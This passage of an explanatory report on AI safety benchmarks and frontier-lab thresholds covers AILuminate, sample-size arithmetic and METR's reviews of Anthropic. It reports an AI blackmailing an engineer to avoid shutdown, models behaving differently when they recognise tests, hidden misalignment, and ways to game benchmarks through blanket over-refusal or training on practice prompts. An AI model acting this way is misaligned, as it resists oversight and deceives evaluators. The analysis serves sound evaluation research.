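The cuts lowered the dangerous skill itself, but not by much. Without them, the new training would have added about 57 points to K3's score, and they removed about a sixth of that gain. They still met Moonshot's stated aim of not pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, because the released model scores below DeepSeek's and would have scored above it without the cuts.

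Many safety benchmarks would give Moonshot no credit for this. If an item counts as failed whenever a model tries to help an attacker, an unsuccessful attempt scores the same as a successful one. SciHazard's formula would distinguish the two because it rates how workable an answer is. A benchmark that weights severe requests heavily but checks only for refusal gives developers little reason to remove the skill.

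### AILuminate's defences

AILuminate has more protection against gaming than most safety benchmarks. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, each language has a practice set of 12,000 public prompts alongside the secret official set. The two sets share no prompts, and a system should score similarly on both. Developers receive only the grades from the official test, so they can't see which prompts their system failed and fix those failures one at a time. MLCommons also keeps the evaluator model private.

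MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing practice results. A developer can try any number of versions on the practice prompts, but its published grade has to come from the official set, so luck on particular practice prompts doesn't affect it. The official test also leaves little room for luck because it has so many equally weighted prompts. If a system fails 2% of them, the standard error from the choice of prompts is only about 0.13 percentage points.

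Over-refusal is the clearest gap in AILuminate. MLCommons acknowledges that a system could get a good grade without giving any useful answers, though it expects such systems to be rare. The 12 hazard categories are public, so a developer could exploit this without seeing the secret prompts by training a model to refuse everything that touches on those categories. This would break AILuminate's rule against tuning to the test, but the violation would not show in the grades.

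The practice prompts are another weak point because they come from the same pool as the official ones. MLCommons asks developers not to train on them, and warns that doing so would make practice results useless for predicting official ones. A model that had simply memorised the practice prompts would score better on them than on the official ones. But the experiments on Claude suggest that training on many similar prompts, with well-written responses, could raise scores on both sets, leaving no such gap, while improving safety elsewhere much less.

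Secret prompts may not stay secret, because an evaluator testing a commercial model usually has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. MLCommons asks developers not to record prompts, and a technical solution may become available. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was working with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others to test a Gemini model on confidential benchmarks in a privacy-preserving environment.

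None of this helps if the model recognises the test. Severe items may be especially easy to recognise, because few real users ask outright for a nerve agent, and few companies give an unsupervised AI system evidence of an affair by the engineer about to shut it down, as the blackmail scenario does. A model could behave well on such items and worse in ordinary use, even if its developer never intended this. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail scenario, so those models could not have been trained on accounts of it, but later models may have been.

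Recognising that a scenario is artificial can also make a model look worse. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. In a version about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much better when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. If a name can change the failure rate that much, evaluators should present each severe situation in several ways, including some that resemble routine office work, and compare the results before weighting any one version heavily.

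## Separate pass/fail thresholds for catastrophic risks

With pass/fail thresholds, an evaluator sets a limit for each severe hazard, and a system that exceeds any limit fails, however well it does elsewhere. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide how many copied song lyrics are as bad as one recipe for a nerve agent. The largest AI developers say they judge catastrophic risks roughly this way.

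In the 1,000-item example, the weights determined whether Model A or Model B looked safer. If a model has to pass every heavy item, Model A passes and Model B fails, regardless of the weights. But Model A's pass is based on only ten responses, which is very little evidence about a rare failure.

### How many items a threshold needs

If a model fails each severe item with probability p, and the items are independent, its chance of getting through n items without a failure is

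chance of passing = (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails 10% of the time passes a ten-item test 35% of the time. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some limit, the evaluator needs a test that a model exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. That takes 299 items for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%, or roughly 3 divided by the limit.

| True failure rate | Passes 10 items | Passes 299 items | Passes 2,995 items |
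|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | almost never |
| 0.1% | 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

A threshold therefore avoids the need to choose weights, but it still requires enough severe items. AILuminate's 1,000 secret prompts on indiscriminate weapons would be enough to test a limit of 0.3%. Rerunning or rewording a few requests helps much less than writing new ones. With ten wordings of each request and a correlation of 0.5 between them, an evaluator would need roughly 1,600 prompts to match 299 independent ones.

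A zero-failure test can also reject good models. A model that fails 0.5% of the time is well within a 1% limit, but it would pass the 299-item test only 22% of the time. Allowing a few failures on a longer test makes such a model more likely to pass, as this table shows for the same limit and 95% confidence.

| Failures allowed | Items needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% |
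|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Testing for several hazards makes this worse. A model with a 0.1% failure rate on each of four hazards passes all four 299-item tests only about 30% of the time. But a model that is over the limit on any one hazard still has at most a 5% chance of passing overall, because it has to pass that hazard's test.

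Setting the limits still requires judgments about exposure and severity, just as setting weights does. Suppose 5,000 people a year ask a service for help with a weapon, and its operator will tolerate one useful answer a year. The limit is then 0.02%, and showing that a model meets it takes about 15,000 items. Attackers can also keep trying. If a model fails on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

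### Which hazards developers judge separately

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds as a common element. A capability threshold is a model ability that would require new safeguards. For instance, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons.

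OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability. In announcing it, OpenAI defined "High" capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as capability that could open up new ones. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to define measurable tiers for each of four risks and to decide, with a safety margin, whether each risk is acceptable.

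| Document | Hazards judged separately |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
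| EU code of practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

(A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.)

None of the four documents calculates a severity-weighted total. Anthropic's policy requires an overall risk assessment as well as one for each threat, but it has no formula for combining them. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. A good result on one hazard can't cancel a bad result on another, but a bad result is not a strict veto because benefits can still outweigh the risk.

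The lists also omit some hazards. Anthropic's four thresholds do not include cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google both have levels for them, and OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in 2025. A hazard without a threshold is much like an item with a weight of zero, at least within that framework.

### Capabilities and failure rates

A capability threshold is easier to test than a limit on failures. If a model can complete a dangerous task half the time when it tries, ten attempts will produce at least one success more than 99.9% of the time. But the evaluator has to get the model to do its best. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it considered the risk of substantially underestimating the models low.

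Once a model has a dangerous capability, safety depends on refusals, filters and monitoring, which should fail very rarely. The evaluator again needs hundreds or thousands of severe items to measure such a low failure rate.

The companies rely more on argument than on fixed tests. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely, and says Anthropic can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's own experts draft the assessment, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google DeepMind (2025) describes "holistic assessments" that end in an explicit decision about whether a risk is acceptable. A commentary on the current version of its framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes several changes but criticises the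 framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

Anthropic's most quantitative threshold concerns automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency together normally improve ninefold in a year, they would improve 81-fold. This definition still leaves room for judgment about the normal rate and the cause of the increase.

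In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply its own threshold to Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from internal evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical capability. This standard rightly requires evidence that a model is below the threshold, rather than evidence that it is above it. If a model fails none of ten items, there is no evidence that its failure rate exceeds a 1% limit, but ten items are too few to rule that out, so the model would not pass under such a rule.

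Documents like these are good evidence of which hazards a company says it will judge separately and who decides, but they can't show that the safeguards are working. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mentions that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter), which worsened its assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The documents also can't show that thresholds prevent more harm than weights would. That would take a comparison with developers who use a weighted total for catastrophic risks, and there don't appear to be any.

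### METR's reviews of Anthropic's judgments

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an example of a "strong argument". One of the eight main claims in its section on misalignment is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that is both pervasive and unknown. Four pieces of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how the models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each on its own supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

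Combining weaker pieces of evidence into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, but these might be. If Anthropic's tests can't detect well-hidden misalignment, they would have missed it in both earlier and current models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

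That last doubt matters most for a pass/fail decision. Suppose an evaluator initially puts the chance of high risk at 10%. If the method rates 95% of low-risk models and 60% of high-risk models as "low", a "low" rating reduces that chance only to about 7%. If the method missed only 5% of high-risk models, the chance would fall to 0.6%. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, which was largely METR's objection.

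A conclusion based on a model's limited capabilities also stops holding as models improve. Anthropic could pass one year and fail the next without its safeguards getting any worse.

The review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could find gaps in the argument but could not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication review. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker to METR than the public evidence suggested.

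METR had raised similar doubts before. In March, METR (2026) questioned how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

METR had much better access by November but still could not determine whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the models were by then improving at well-specified tasks about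 twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

An estimate of "about twice as fast" is right at a threshold of "double", so small choices about the baseline could decide the result. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so the company did not have to wait for clearer measurements.

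### Pressure at the cut-off

A threshold rewards a developer for moving from just above the limit to just below it, but not for improving further. With a 1% limit and a perfect test, a developer would have no reason to reduce a failure rate of 0.9%. Regulators see the same problem with hospitals near the cut-off for losing a safety star.

Noise in real tests weakens this objection. On the 299-item test, reducing the failure rate from 0.5% to 0.1% raises the chance of passing from 22% to 74%, so the developer has a strong reason to leave a margin. Intermediate levels also weaken it. OpenAI has two levels, and Google added "tracked capability levels" to its critical ones in April 2026.

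Because results are noisy, a developer can also improve its chance of passing by testing repeatedly. A model exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, but if a developer tests ten such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. An evaluator who knows about all ten attempts can compensate by using a test of 528 items, which brings the overall chance back to about 5%. Unreported attempts are harder to correct for, which is a good reason to let only the evaluator run the official test.

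### Redrawing the limits

A developer that sets its own limits can move them when they become inconvenient. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but a limit that used to bind the company now depends partly on what its competitors do.

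Some of the later changes were clarifications. In April 2026, Anthropic specified that its automated research threshold refers to doubling the rate of AI progress, because readers had pointed out that the wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat better. Outsiders can't easily tell an improved definition from a relaxed one, especially when models are close to the threshold. Anthropic wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its earlier AI research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

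Weights are just as open to revision as limits. NOHARM's weight for a moderate error went from 5 to 8 between versions, and such a change is easier to overlook than a change in a published limit. Anthropic keeps a dated log of its revisions, which at least lets critics compare them. A better solution would be for someone other than the developer to set the limits. Anthropic's policy says it would probably be best for third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

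Third parties would need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to game them. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions. An outsider can check a limit of "no failures on 299 secret items" much more easily than "a strong argument". But such a limit covers only hazards that someone can turn into test items, and hidden misalignment may not be one of them.

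### Misgraded items

One grading mistake can make a good model fail a zero-failure test. If a judge wrongly flags one safe response in a thousand, a perfect model fails the 299-item test 26% of the time. If the judge wrongly flags one in a hundred, the model fails 95% of the time. Under a weighted average, the same mistake would only make the score somewhat worse.

Experts can correct most of these errors by rechecking every flagged response, since a model close to passing will have very few. Missed failures are harder to correct because nobody rechecks them. If a judge misses a random 10% of failures, the evaluator needs only 332 items instead of 299. If it always misses one type of failure, such as dangerous instructions written in an unfamiliar technical style, no number of items will be enough. Experts should therefore also read a sample of the responses that passed.

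### Minimum rules and separate reports

A pass/fail threshold doesn't rank the models that pass. This may not matter for a catastrophic hazard, since the decision is whether to release a model at all, and a buyer can rank the passing models by their results on routine items. But the threshold doesn't help a buyer choose between models that all fail.

Taking the worst result over all hazards gives a ranking in which good results can't hide a bad one. MLCommons used this rule in version 0.5 of its benchmark. But the hazards have to be on a common scale first. The failure rates below are invented.

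| | Limit | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.4% |
| Cyberattacks | 1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Fraud | 5% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Average failure rate | | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Worst failure rate | | 4% | 0.5% |
| Worst rate as a multiple of its limit | | 0.8 | 4 |
| Result under separate limits | | Pass | Fail |

Model D looks better on the average and on the worst raw failure rate, because the fraud rate dominates both. It looks much worse when we divide each rate by its limit. But this counts a weapons failure 50 times as much as a fraud failure, so the designer who sets the limits is also choosing severity weights.

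Taking the minimum score across categories also tends to select a category that did badly by chance. Suppose a system's true failure rate is 2% in each of 12 categories, with 1,000 prompts per category. Its worst category will typically show a failure rate of about 2.7%. With more categories or fewer prompts in each, that rate would typically be higher, even if the system were equally safe. The minimum also gives developers a narrow incentive, since only an improvement in the worst category changes the result.

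The remaining option is to report each hazard separately, without a total. This keeps all the information and lets readers apply their own priorities, so a hospital and a bank could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same results. Each result still needs a confidence interval suited to small samples, because the usual one has zero width when a model passes every item.

Reporting results separately doesn't oblige anyone to act on a bad result, and readers who want a single number will calculate one. The Center for AI Safety's AI Dashboard, for example, averages six quite different tests, so a good result on one can offset a bad result on another. Separate results prevent this only if someone has also decided how bad a result must be to stop a release.
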